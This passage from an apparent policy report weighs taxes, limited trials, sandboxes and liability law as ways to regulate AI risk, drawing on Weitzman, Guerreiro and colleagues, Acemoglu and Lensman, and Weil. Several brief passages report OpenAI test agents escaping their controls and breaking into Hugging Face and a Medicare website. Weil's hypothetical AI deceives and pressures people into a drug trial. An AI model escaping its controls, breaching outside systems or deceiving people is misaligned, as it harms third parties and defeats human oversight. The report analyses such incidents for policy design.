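- If each further week is worth $40m less, the order does better by an average of $60m. Stopping after eight weeks leaves important tests undone, and going on to 12 adds little.

Weitzman's formula for the average advantage of a price is

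σ² × (c − b) / (2c²)

where c is how fast the cost of a further unit rises, b is how fast its benefit falls and σ² is the variance of the surprise in costs. A price does better when c is larger than b.

Uncertainty about the benefits does not appear in the formula because it causes the same loss under both rules, so not knowing how dangerous AI is doesn't by itself favour a quantity rule. It does favour one if the costs and benefits of testing rise together. For example, if the most dangerous models are also the hardest to test, a developer that receives a fixed payment will test those models least.

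Weitzman also found that prices do better when there are many producers with unrelated costs, because those with low costs then produce more. This advantage is probably small in AI, where a few companies use similar methods. He warned that practical matters could outweigh the formula. For example, a regulator may be able to check whether a company has met a standard but not measure how far it exceeds or misses it, which favours a quantity rule. In climate policy, Hill (2024), *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty*, finds that emissions permits do better than taxes when it is severely uncertain how fast the costs of cutting emissions rise.

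In Weitzman's comparison, the producer can respond sensibly to a price because it learns its own costs, but a developer facing a charge for harm also has to judge how likely the harm is.

### Full liability and an optimistic developer

Suppose the developer in the earlier example must pay for all the harm and can afford to, but sincerely believes that the chance of disaster is 0.1% when it is actually 1%. It expects halving that chance to save only $0.25bn in damages, so it declines to spend $1bn on the precaution. It also expects to pay only $0.5bn in damages if it releases the model without the precaution, when the true expected figure is $5bn.

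Milder optimism would have the same effect. The developer takes the precaution only if it puts the chance of disaster at 0.4% or higher. A court could correct for the developer's optimism by multiplying the damages by ten, but only if it knew that the developer's estimate was ten times too low. If the estimate was right, the multiplied damages would lead the developer to pay for precautions that cost up to ten times what they were worth.

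A tax on expected harm avoids this problem because the regulator calculates the tax from its own 1% estimate, so the developer takes the precaution whatever it believes about the risk. But Guerreiro and colleagues show in the May 2026 version of their paper that such taxes can still fail when a developer also decides how widely to try out a system whose dangers nobody yet knows.

### When to release a new system

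In their model, a single developer can sell an AI system to up to N identical households over two periods. The developer can start with a limited number of users, then either withdraw the system or sell it to everyone. Each user does some harm to every household, so the total harm grows with the number of users.

Three quantities determine whether a full release is worthwhile, leaving aside anything people might learn from it:

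- v is what the system is worth to a user, after subtracting the harm the user expects it to do to him. The developer has no competitors, so it charges this full amount.
- h is the harm that one user is expected to do to each household.
- χ (the Greek letter chi) is the developer's own exposure to the harm. It is 0 if the developer is unaffected and 1 if the developer suffers as much as one household.

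The developer releases the system if

v ≥ χ × h_D

and a planner who cares about everyone releases it if

v ≥ (N + χ) × h_R

where h_D is the developer's estimate of the harm and h_R is the regulator's.

Suppose v is $100 and there are 100 million households. The planner releases the system only if each user causes no more than $100 of harm to everyone combined. A developer with an exposure of 1 releases it if each user causes no more than $100 of harm to the developer alone, even though each user could then cause $10bn of harm to the whole population. A developer with an exposure of 0 releases the system however great the harm.

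Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that developers are at least as optimistic as the regulator, which makes them even more willing to release. The gap widens further if users overlook the harm they do to themselves, because they will pay more than the system is worth to them.

### The value of a limited trial

A trial can be worthwhile even if an immediate release isn't. Suppose the regulator thinks there is an 80% chance that the system is harmless and a 20% chance that each user does $1,000 of harm to others every year. The expected harm is $200 per user per year, more than the $100 the system is worth to each user. But if a trial showed that the system was harmless, all 100 million households could use it the following year, for a gain of $10bn. If the trial showed that it was dangerous, the regulator would withdraw it. The expected value of finding out is therefore 80% of $10bn, or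 $8bn.

Each trial user costs society an expected $100, so the trial should not be larger than necessary. Guerreiro and colleagues write the chance that a trial produces useful information as

(n / K)^α

where n is the number of trial users and K is the smallest number that guarantees an answer. The exponent α is below 1, so each additional user helps less than the one before.

Suppose α is one half and only a release to all 100 million households would guarantee an answer. A trial with 1 million users then has a 10% chance of producing one, and a trial with 4 million has a 20% chance. The best size is 16 million, where one more user would add $100 to the expected value of the information. That trial has a 40% chance of producing an answer, so its expected value is $3.2bn, and it costs $1.6bn. If it produces no answer, the system stays off the market.

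### Comparing taxes with limits

Now suppose the developer thinks the chance that the system is dangerous is only 2%. The developer's own exposure is 0, it can pay any tax, and it gives both years equal weight. The table shows the outcome under different rules, using the regulator's 20% estimate to calculate the gain to society.

| Rule | Users in the first year | Expected net gain over two years |
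|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 100 million | −$20bn |
| Tax on realised harm | 100 million | −$2bn |
| Permanent ban | None | $0 |
| Tax on expected harm | 24 million | $1.52bn |
| Limited trial, then approval or withdrawal | 16 million | $1.60bn |

Guerreiro and colleagues prove that a tax on realised harm achieves the first best if the developer and the regulator hold the same beliefs. Under this tax, a developer that shared the regulator's estimate would run the 16-million-user trial without being required to. The optimistic developer expects to pay only $20 in tax per user, so it sells to everyone immediately, which by the regulator's estimate is worse than banning the system.

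Under the tax on expected harm, the developer earns $100 from each trial user and owes $200 in tax. It accepts the loss because it hopes to earn $10bn the following year. But it thinks the chance of a good result is 98%, so it values the trial too highly and recruits 24 million users.

If the regulator knew what the developer believed, it could correct for this by raising the tax to $222.50 per user, and the developer would choose 16 million trial users. Guerreiro and colleagues show that taxes on expected harm can achieve the first-best outcome when beliefs differ but everyone knows what they are. Their formula also corrects for any disagreement about how much harm the developer itself would suffer.

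Asking developers what they believe wouldn't work, because an optimist could lower its tax by pretending to be more pessimistic. Charging every developer the same rate wouldn't work either, because at $222.50 per user, a developer that agreed with the regulator would recruit only about 11 million users. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that when beliefs are private, a linear tax, which charges the same amount for each user, generally can't achieve the first best.

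Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator set a maximum size for the trial, then use the results to approve or withdraw the system. They prove that this rule achieves the first best in their model. In the example, every developer would choose to recruit all 16 million users, and the regulator doesn't need to know what any of them believes.

In the example, however, the rule is only $0.08bn better than the tax on expected harm. Even in the full model, a linear tax can get the final decision right, because the regulator can charge nothing if the system is beneficial and take all the revenue if it is not. The tax gets only the size of the trial wrong. The much larger improvement, from a loss of $2bn to a gain of about $1.5bn, comes from using the regulator's estimate before the harm occurs, and a tax can also use that estimate.

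Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that a discontinuous tax could produce the same result as their rule. The government would charge nothing if the developer recruited exactly the right number of trial users, and would otherwise take at least all of the developer's revenue. Such a tax is effectively a limit with a very large fine, so the practical question is whether a limit is easier to write into law and enforce.

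### If the regulator is wrong

Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer's 2% estimate is correct, immediate release in the example is worth $17.8bn over the two years and the limited trial only $5.2bn. The regulator's caution then costs society $12.6bn, and a tax on realised harm would have been better.

They accept that taxes on realised harm work well when developers know much more than regulators and the two disagree little about risk. Liability therefore suits a developer that is better informed, and approval suits one that is merely more optimistic, but the regulator may be unable to tell which kind it is dealing with.

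### What a trial can and cannot reveal

The rule also depends on being able to withdraw a system that proves dangerous. If the first release can't be undone, Guerreiro and colleagues find that the regulator should simply allow systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the rest. This matters for models with published weights, because a developer can't retrieve copies that other people have downloaded. But their irreversible case doesn't consider a trial on the developer's own servers before the weights are published.

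Trials are most useful for detecting harms that happen often, such as fraud or bad medical advice. They reveal much less about rare disasters, because even a dangerous model will probably get through a trial without causing one. If a full release carries a 1% chance of disaster, and a trial with a tenth of the users carries a tenth of that risk, the trial will end without a disaster 99.9% of the time. For the same reason, a record without disasters is weak evidence of a developer's care.

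Experts who look for dangerous abilities could learn more than this. Guerreiro and colleagues mention this kind of testing, called red-teaming, but model only trials with users. Those users might also be unrepresentative. A trial among carefully chosen companies, for example, would show little about what criminals would do with the system. A limit on users also would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face and the Medicare website, because those models were still in testing.

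### What the developer chooses to build

The claim that the rule achieves the first best assumes the system already exists. In the September 2024 version of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues also let the developer choose how innovative to make the system, with more innovative systems being riskier. They concluded that testing and approval would not guarantee an efficient outcome, because the developer might choose the wrong level of innovation.

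The later version leaves out that choice, and neither version includes a separate safety measure like the $1bn precaution. A regulator could refuse to approve a system without the precaution, which would give the developer a strong reason to take it. But the regulator would need to be able to verify that the developer had taken it, so hidden action would still be a problem.

Competition could also make the rule harder to apply. If a regulator restricts one developer, customers may switch to its rivals. Applying the same limits to every developer would prevent this, but only among companies the regulator has authority over. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite work by Callander and Li suggesting that competition makes it harder for regulators to get reliable information. Established companies earn money from existing products, so they share some of the regulator's interest in keeping out innovations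 that would make things worse. A newcomer has no such income to lose and will push for approval whenever it would profit.

### Learning by waiting or by using

A trial makes sense if people learn about a system's dangers by using it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, instead assume that society learns over time, no matter how few industries have adopted the technology. They argue that people can gradually recognise many possible misuses before adoption is widespread.

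The main illustration assumes a 20% chance that a new technology will eventually cause a disaster. If it is going to, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. The estimated chance therefore falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. If the disaster happens, each industry using the technology has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back, and the annual damage is between one and five times the industry's output.

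With these numbers, industries should adopt the technology slowly, starting with those where it would do the least damage. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology's productivity grows by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old technology, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, while a short delay gives up little of a benefit that keeps growing long into the future. The result reverses for industries where the damage would be smaller than the output.

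Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too early. Acemoglu and Lensman's remedy is a tax on each industry's use of the technology. Suppose the damage in an industry would be four times its output and its firms would bear half. With the slower growth rate, the initial tax is the product of three numbers:

- the chance of a disaster in the coming year, which is 1%
- the chance that the industry could not switch back, which is one half
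- the present value of the damage that its firms would ignore, which is about 143 times the industry's annual output

The tax therefore comes to about 71% of the industry's output.

Charging every industry the same rate can fail because it doesn't change which industries adopt the technology first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A regulator could instead let low-risk industries use the technology freely and bar the others until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox, although it limits which industries can use the technology rather than how many people take part in a trial.

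Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about speed. He argues that if regulators learn about harms only when people use AI, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals problems sooner, and that this argument is stronger if adoption can be reversed. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises why he thinks some harms, such as misinformation and disruption to education, are hard to assess without releasing AI into the market. Sam Altman has made a similar case for OpenAI's approach, saying that the only way to deal with AI's risks is "to ship product and learn".

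In the trial example, the best policy and its expected gain depend on how people learn about the risk. If the answer would emerge within a year without anyone using the system, the regulator should wait, for an expected gain of $8bn. If a trial with 1 million users would provide the answer, the regulator should run one, for a gain of $7.9bn. If only universal use would guarantee an answer, the best trial has 16 million users and the gain is $1.6bn.

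The right approach probably depends on the type of harm. Gans's argument for speed is weak for pathogen design, because specialists can test whether a model helps with it before release, and a mistake could be irreversible. His argument is stronger for effects on schools or workplaces, which depend on how large numbers of people use AI. Even in those cases, a limited release may be enough to reveal the harms. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends more small-scale experiments, rather than a pause, to find harms while they can still be contained.

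To set the 16-million limit in the example, the regulator had to know how quickly a trial would produce information. *Robust Technology Regulation*, a 2025 paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, considers regulators who don't know how companies learn. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, it finds that these regulators should use an adaptive sandbox, in which the limit changes over time. For instance, a regulator might start with 1 million users and raise the limit as reassuring results come in.

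### Sandboxes and staged releases

Regulators already use limited trials in other industries. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced a sandbox in 2015 that lets companies try new financial products on a small number of customers, and Guerreiro and colleagues report that more than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach. The United States and Germany have similar programmes for self-driving cars. These trials can produce useful evidence fairly quickly, because customers complain about bad products and cars have minor accidents and near misses. There may be no comparable minor incidents to warn of catastrophic risks from AI.

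Guerreiro and colleagues see the European Union's AI Act as close to their rule because it bans some uses and provides for sandboxes and real-world tests. But in their model the regulator can require a trial, whereas companies choose whether to apply to the Act's sandboxes, and an optimistic developer might see no reason to. The Act also applies stricter rules to uses it classes as high-risk, such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement, which is closer to Acemoglu and Lensman's industry-by-industry approach.

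In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model under Project Glasswing. Guerreiro and colleagues describe this as the kind of voluntary trial their model predicts, meant to learn about risks before a wider release. They say that when they first presented their paper, many people found it implausible that a company would do this.

In the model, an unregulated developer holds back only if it expects to lose more from a full release than it would earn. A company that suffered only as much harm as one household would almost never hold back. Anthropic may have had more to lose, for example through lawsuits or damage to its reputation. It may also have had other reasons to restrict access, such as giving software companies time to fix security flaws.

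Project Glasswing shows that a developer will sometimes limit a release voluntarily, but not that it will choose the right limit. Anthropic decided who could use the model and could also decide when to release it more widely. Guerreiro and colleagues would give both decisions to a regulator, because in their economic model an unregulated developer tends to run too large a trial and then release systems that do more harm than good.

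## Liability for harm

A regulator that taxes or approves AI systems acts on its own estimate of the risk, whereas liability relies more on the developer's estimate. Most liability rules belong to tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breaches of contract.

In the earlier example, the developer bore 5% of the harm from a disaster and would have taken the $1bn precaution only if it bore more than 40%. Damages raise that share, though seldom to 100%. Suppose half of the victims sue, and half of those can prove their case. The developer then pays for a quarter of the harm, which is less than 40%, so it still skips the precaution. In *Punitive Damages* (1998), Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that courts should multiply damages to make up for the cases in which injurers escape liability, which here would mean multiplying by four.

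Courts may also leave part of the loss out of damages. In the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), law professor Gabriel Weil explained that relatives who sue over a death can recover their own losses, such as financial support, but in almost every US state they get nothing for the value of the victim's life to the victim. Damages can therefore fall far short of the social cost even if everyone sues and wins.

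### What a court has to know

Under negligence, a victim must show that the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Economists usually call a precaution reasonable if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents, which is the social condition C < d × H from the earlier example. The court therefore needs to know what the precaution cost, how much it would have lowered the risk and whether the developer took it. If the court thought the $1bn precaution lowered the chance of disaster by only 0.1 percentage points, it would value the precaution at $0.5bn and not hold the developer liable for skipping it.

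Courts can order a developer to hand over its records, so they may learn more than customers could about how careful the developer was. But they learn this only after the harm, and the records may not show what the developer failed to investigate.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm its system causes, no matter how careful it was. The court needs to establish the harm and its cause, but not the cost or value of any precaution. The developer weighs those itself, using test results that nobody else may have seen. Weil told Filan that this is the main advantage of liability over detailed regulation, since the government doesn't have to know which steps would make a system safe. But because strict liability relies on the developer's own judgment, it is weak against a developer that sincerely underestimates the risk.

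Product liability falls between strict liability and negligence. A manufacturer is strictly liable for a product that leaves the factory with a flaw that isn't part of its design. But a dangerous AI model will usually have the weights its developer meant to release, so its victims would have to show a defective design or an inadequate warning. In many US states, a design is defective only if a reasonable alternative would have prevented the injury. That test raises most of the questions a court has to answer in a negligence case.

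| Standard | What the victim must show, besides harm and its cause | Whether a careful developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take | No |
| Product liability for a design defect | A reasonable alternative design, in many US states | Usually not |
| Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity | That the activity is abnormally dangerous | Yes |

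Product liability also covers only products that a company supplies commercially, so it probably wouldn't apply to the unsold research prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in.

If a business uses a developer's model and it causes harm, a court may also have to decide which company should pay. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports earlier findings that the business can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous, or as the developer comes to know more about them than the business does. It argues that developers should bear more of the liability in these cases.

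### Care and the amount of activity

Negligence and strict liability also differ in how much risky activity they lead to. Shavell showed this in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) for accidents in which one side creates the danger and strangers suffer the harm. If courts set the standard of care correctly, both rules lead people to take the same care. But under negligence, people who take that care pay nothing for the accidents that still happen, so they engage in the activity too much.

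Suppose courts are fully informed and the developer can pay any award. Under either negligence or strict liability, the developer takes the $1bn precaution, because it would otherwise risk far more in damages. Under negligence, it then owes nothing for the remaining 0.5% chance of disaster, so releasing the model costs it $1bn. Under strict liability, the release costs it $3.5bn, the same as it costs society. A developer that expects to earn $2bn from the model would release it under negligence and cancel it under strict liability.

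In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that courts rarely ask questions like whether a careful company would have released the model at all, though in theory they could. When a driver hits a pedestrian, for example, a court asks whether he was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether he needed such a heavy car.

Strict liability can weaken victims' incentive to protect themselves. Services Australia, for instance, would have less reason to fix flaws in its website if it expected full compensation for any break-in. Courts can restore this incentive by awarding less to careless victims. But Shavell found that careful victims would still have too little reason to limit their exposure, and that none of the usual liability rules leads both injurers and victims to choose the right level of activity.

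Developers often object that strict liability would hold back innovation. Weil replies that if a system's benefits exceed its risks, the developer and its customers should be willing to pay for both. This argument holds only if the developer can collect enough of the benefits. Suppose a model would bring society $6bn in benefits, but the developer could earn only $3bn because rivals copy the idea and customers keep the rest. If the developer had to bear the full cost of $3.5bn, it would cancel the release even though the benefits to society exceed the cost. In such cases, strict liability may need to be combined with a subsidy.

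### Weil's proposal

Weil's case for extending liability to catastrophes has five premises:

1. Training and deploying advanced AI endangers outsiders, and the price of the product doesn't reflect that danger.
2. Negligence law will leave much of this harm with the victims. When nobody knows how to make a system safe, a victim can seldom name the precaution that would have done so.
3. Courts or legislatures can treat the work as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, and so make developers strictly liable.
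4. Most of the expected harm comes from uninsurable risks, meaning disasters so large that no court award or insurance policy could in practice pay for them.
5. Some smaller accidents have the same causes as those disasters and happen much more often.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil concludes that after such a small accident, the developer should pay for both the harm it did and the uninsurable risk it took. The second payment would be punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. He describes this as collecting in advance the expected liability for disasters that could never lead to a successful lawsuit.

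His main example is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and some fall ill. Nobody intended the deception. If the system would deceive people for this purpose, a jury might conclude that its developer could not have ruled out something much worse.

Suppose the model in the running example has a 10% chance of causing a small accident of this kind, as well as its 1% chance of a $500bn disaster. The precaution halves both. Write q for the chance of disaster and a for the chance of a small accident, with H for the harm as before. The charge per accident is then

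(q × H) / a

which is $5bn divided by 10%, or $50bn. Without the precaution, the developer expects to pay 10% of $50bn, which is the full $5bn of expected catastrophe loss. With it, the developer expects to pay $2.5bn. It saves $2.5bn by spending $1bn, so it takes the precaution.

If a precaution reduces the chances of a small accident and of a disaster by the same proportion, the correct charge stays at $50bn. The jury needs to estimate the harm a disaster would cause and the number of small accidents to expect for each disaster, here ten. It doesn't need to know whether the developer took the precaution.

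These quantities are hard to estimate, and Weil expects experts to disagree about them in court. He argues that mistakes by individual juries are tolerable as long as juries are not biased in one direction, because developers respond to the damages they expect to pay on average. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a simpler rule, in which damages would rise by a fixed formula with the number of listed warning signs an accident showed. Weil considers the formula arbitrary and doubts that many of the signs can be judged yes or no, but he would welcome a simpler formula that tracked the risk well.

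### Fixing only the small accidents

A developer could avoid the $50bn charge without making a disaster any less likely. Suppose a $0.1bn software patch lowers the chance of a small accident from 10% to 1% but leaves the chance of disaster at 1%. If the charge stays fixed, the patch saves the developer $4.5bn in expected payments. Society has fewer small accidents, but it also loses most of the warnings they would have provided.

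Weil acknowledges this danger. He would scale punitive damages by how much the measures that would have prevented the accident would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. If the cheap patch was the obvious way to prevent the accident, the developer would owe little or nothing beyond compensation. This removes the excessive reward for the patch, but also the reward for the $1bn precaution, which would have lowered the chance of disaster.

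Conversely, suppose another $1bn measure halves the chance of disaster but leaves small accidents as common as before. If the charge stays at $50bn, the developer expects to pay $5bn with or without the measure, so it refuses the measure even though it is worth $2.5bn to society. A court could halve the charge for developers that had taken the measure, but it would first have to find out which ones had, which brings back the problem of unseen care.

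Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, model products that partly run themselves, such as self-driving cars. The AI can cause ordinary accidents that harm third parties, and may also create a risk of harm so large that full liability is impractical. In their model, products can end up with too much autonomy, and raising liability for ordinary losses above the actual harm can correct this and improve welfare.

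An example with numbers invented for this report shows why. Suppose giving a fleet of cars more autonomy earns the maker $12m, causes $10m of ordinary accidents and adds $5m of expected catastrophic harm for which nobody could collect damages. If the maker pays only for the ordinary accidents, it goes ahead, and society loses a net $3m. If courts charge it 1.5 times the ordinary harm, it faces the full $15m and does not go ahead.

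The gain can outweigh a fall in safety research. Research might fall, for instance, because making an AI safer brings less benefit if the product relies on it less.

The version of the paper that *The Economic Journal* published in 2026 distinguishes two kinds of research. Chen and Hua find that if research lowers the AI's risks in general, a well-designed liability rule can lead to the efficient amount of both research and autonomy. If research targets only the extreme risk, liability can't achieve full efficiency, and regulations that limit that risk can do better. Liability may fall short in this case because extra damages for ordinary harm give the developer no reason to pay for research that, like the $1bn measure, leaves small accidents unchanged.

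### Too few warnings

Premise 5 also requires enough small accidents. Weil calculates that punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 warning accidents for every uninsurable catastrophe, but only up to ten times that loss if there are ten.

He told Filan that, as he understood it, insurance policies cover at most about $10bn. If the developer in the example could pay no more than that per accident, its payments for the ten accidents expected for each disaster would cover $100bn of the $500bn. Halving the chance of an accident would save the developer an expected $0.5bn (5% of $10bn), so it would skip the $1bn precaution. The charge per accident would have to be at least $20bn for the precaution to be worth its cost to the developer.

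The rule can work without any accidents happening, because developers who expect to pay for accidents may take enough care to avoid them, provided the law is clear in advance. But a highly capable system might behave well until it could do enormous damage, in which case developers would have no small accidents to expect. Weil accepts that such dangers would require other policies.

The break-in at Hugging Face looks like a warning accident, because the agents escaped their controls but did limited damage. It also shows that such accidents are hard to interpret. OpenAI's tighter isolation of its test systems makes another break-in less likely, but a court would need expert evidence to decide whether the isolation also makes the models less dangerous in use.

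### Limits on punitive damages

Current US law would probably prevent a court from awarding $50bn in damages for a small accident. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, so careful developers would not owe them even if the law made them strictly liable for compensation.

The U.S. Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court overturned a jury's award of $145m in punitive damages on top of $1m in compensation, and said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. If a small accident did $10m of harm, a nine-to-one limit would allow $90m in punitive damages, less than 0.2% of the charge in the example.

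Another difficulty is that the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) bars juries from punishing a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, and Weil's charge is almost entirely for danger to such people. Juries may still consider the risk to the public when they judge how blameworthy the conduct was, but that falls short of charging the defendant for that risk.

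Weil thinks a statute might overcome these objections by giving developers clear notice of what they could owe. Fair notice was one of the Court's concerns in *Williams*, but the Court also worried about arbitrary punishment and about one state imposing its policy on others, and clear notice wouldn't fully resolve those concerns. A legislature could instead make the charge a fine payable to the state, though the Constitution also bans excessive fines.

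Weil does not expect courts to adopt his approach to punitive damages on their own. He told Filan that courts had ignored similar advice from Polinsky and Shavell, and that when legislatures change tort law, they almost always make it harder to sue. He hopes that lawmakers who become alarmed enough to consider banning some AI models will see liability as a milder alternative.

### Liability or regulation first

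Other legal scholars give liability a smaller role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung described it as a way to fill gaps until governments pass proper regulation. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the central problem, which is that developers don't bear the risks they create. He has also argued that regulation requires more knowledge than liability, because a regulator must know both how large a risk is and what to do about it.

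Ramakrishnan (2026) goes further in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, arguing that liability alone is inadequate and in some respects perverse while society depends on developers to discover the dangers of their own systems. Negligence law can discourage developers from testing for those dangers. If a developer tests for a danger, finds it and releases the model anyway, its own report becomes the victim's best evidence, whereas a developer that never ran the test is harder to blame. Strict liability is better in this respect because the developer owes the same damages whether or not it tested, so it gains from any test that helps it prevent harm cheaply.

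Product liability can create a similar problem. Under US law, a product malfunctions when it fails to do what its maker plainly intended. Geistfeld (2026) observes in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* that developers write safety measures as goals, such as "do not crash", so every crash is a malfunction for which the developer is strictly liable. He calls this a "perfection tax". A developer that adds a filter blocking 99 of every 100 dangerous answers might owe damages for the one that gets through, while a developer with no filter has nothing that could malfunction.

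Geistfeld would ask instead whether the product was more dangerous than adequately warned consumers would expect. This test removes the penalty for adding a filter, but it suits customers better than outsiders, who never saw the warning or agreed to the risk. Making both developers strictly liable for all the harm their products cause would also remove the penalty, because the developer with the filter would cause less harm and pay less.

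### Proving the cause

Even under strict liability, victims have to prove that the developer's system caused their loss. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) explains that when a system acts without human involvement, the damage is hard to connect to anything a person did, so the proof has to focus on the system's behaviour, and the developer usually holds those records. Even Hugging Face, which has its own security staff, did not know at first whose agents had attacked it.

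Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, considers the difficulty of proving causation manageable. Courts already decide medical malpractice cases in which nobody can be sure that better treatment would have saved the patient. The comparison works when the victim knows which system was involved, but it is less helpful when someone catches an engineered disease and can't tell whether its makers used an AI model, or which one.

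Courts also limit liability to harm of a foreseeable kind. Developers have warned publicly that AI systems may escape control, so such harm is foreseeable in general terms. But nobody may foresee exactly how it happens. Whether victims win could therefore depend on how broadly a judge describes the accident. Weil expects this to vary from case to case.

### Misuse by other people

Proof becomes harder still when a third party misuses a model. Weil gives the example of someone who gets past a model's safeguards and uses the model to run an internet scam. He thinks a US court would be unlikely to hold the developer liable if it did all the usual testing before release, even if its engineers knew the safeguards might fail.

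*Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* argues that the maker should normally pay for harm caused by misuse. Even if each person could easily use a product properly, some of its many users won't, so only the maker can prevent misuse across all of them. The argument is strongest for careless misuse, since punishment can also deter deliberate wrongdoers such as fraudsters. Making the developer liable needn't excuse the fraudster. Under joint and several liability, victims can collect the full sum from either, and whoever pays can then seek a share from the other.

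Full liability for misuse can also make a developer pay for harm it didn't cause. In the earlier example of a model with published weights, publication raised the chance of a fraud against a pensioner from 1% to 3%. If the fraudster uses the published model in every case, about one fraud in three would have happened anyway with another model. A court can't tell whether a particular fraud was one of those, so it would make the developer pay for all of them. Liability doesn't cover some other effects of publishing at all. Weil notes that if publication helps rivals catch up and another company responds by rushing out a dangerous system, the victims could hardly sue the first developer.

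### European law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date.

The Directive deals directly with hidden information. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and, if the manufacturer refuses, presume that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its effects, the victim may need to show only that the defect or effects are likely, and the manufacturer then has to disprove them. The manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the victim on the grounds that a third party's act contributed to the damage.

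But the Directive protects only natural persons, for injury, damage to property and loss of data that they don't use professionally, so Hugging Face could not have claimed under it. Manufacturers can also escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state has removed that defence. This defence matters for risks that nobody yet understands, which are the ones Weil most wants developers to pay for. *New product liability in the Age of AI* (de Boiscuillé, 2026) concludes that the reform extends product liability to AI but remains an updated version of the old system, with a limited ability to compensate victims.

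The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have helped people who sued for careless conduct rather than a defective product, by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault caused what the system did. Claims for careless conduct therefore still depend on each country's own law.

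### American law and pending cases

The United States has no equivalent federal statute, and most claims depend on state law. Geistfeld (2025), in *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI*, notes that courts are only starting to decide whether software is a product or a service. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes how the protection from liability that American software has had for decades is beginning to weaken.

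One early test was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother blamed a companion chatbot for her son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The parents of another teenager, Adam Raine, brought similar claims against OpenAI in a California court in August 2025.

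Those cases concern harm to users, while British Columbia's suit over the mass school shooting concerns harm to third parties. It also raises the questions of misuse and causation more directly, because a person rather than a model did the killing. The two suits over the Hugging Face break-in could show whether courts will hold a developer responsible for what its agents do before they are released.

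### Two model bills

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, published two bills for US states to adopt. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026) presents the first as extending the strict liability that already applies to other extremely dangerous activities.

That bill, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than about 10²⁶ calculations. They would be strictly liable for harm that reaches any of these thresholds:

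- 100 deaths
- serious injury or illness in 500 people
- more than $1bn of property damage within 12 months
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes in the five years after publication, including those involving altered versions of the model. Businesses that only use the model would be exempt, and developers could not shift the cost to them by contract.

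The bill adopts Weil's third premise but not his remedy for uninsurable risks. It imposes strict liability where damages are most likely to exceed what a developer can pay, and leaves smaller accidents to existing law. If an AI system running a drug trial tricked a few dozen people into taking a dangerous drug, the harm would fall below every threshold in the bill, so the developer would face no new liability for the larger danger the incident revealed.

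Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* also covers smaller harms. It classes advanced models as products and their developers as manufacturers. In deciding whether a model was defective, a court would consider whether people could have stopped it in time, how well the developer protected it against theft and misuse, and how thoroughly it was tested. Following the industry's current practice would not by itself be a defence. A developer could avoid liability by proving that someone else's substantial alteration caused the harm, but not if it should have known that releasing the model would make that alteration possible.

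To apply these factors, a court must assess the developer's care, much as in a negligence case. To make that possible, the bill would require developers to keep test results, incident reports and records of their models' behaviour for at least six years. If the records were missing, the court could assume they would have counted against the developer.

### Protection from suit in return for certification

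Some proposals would reduce developers' liability in exchange for more oversight. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, considers immunity from lawsuits for developers that accept audits and disclose information. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have given developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage if a state-approved private body had certified their models.

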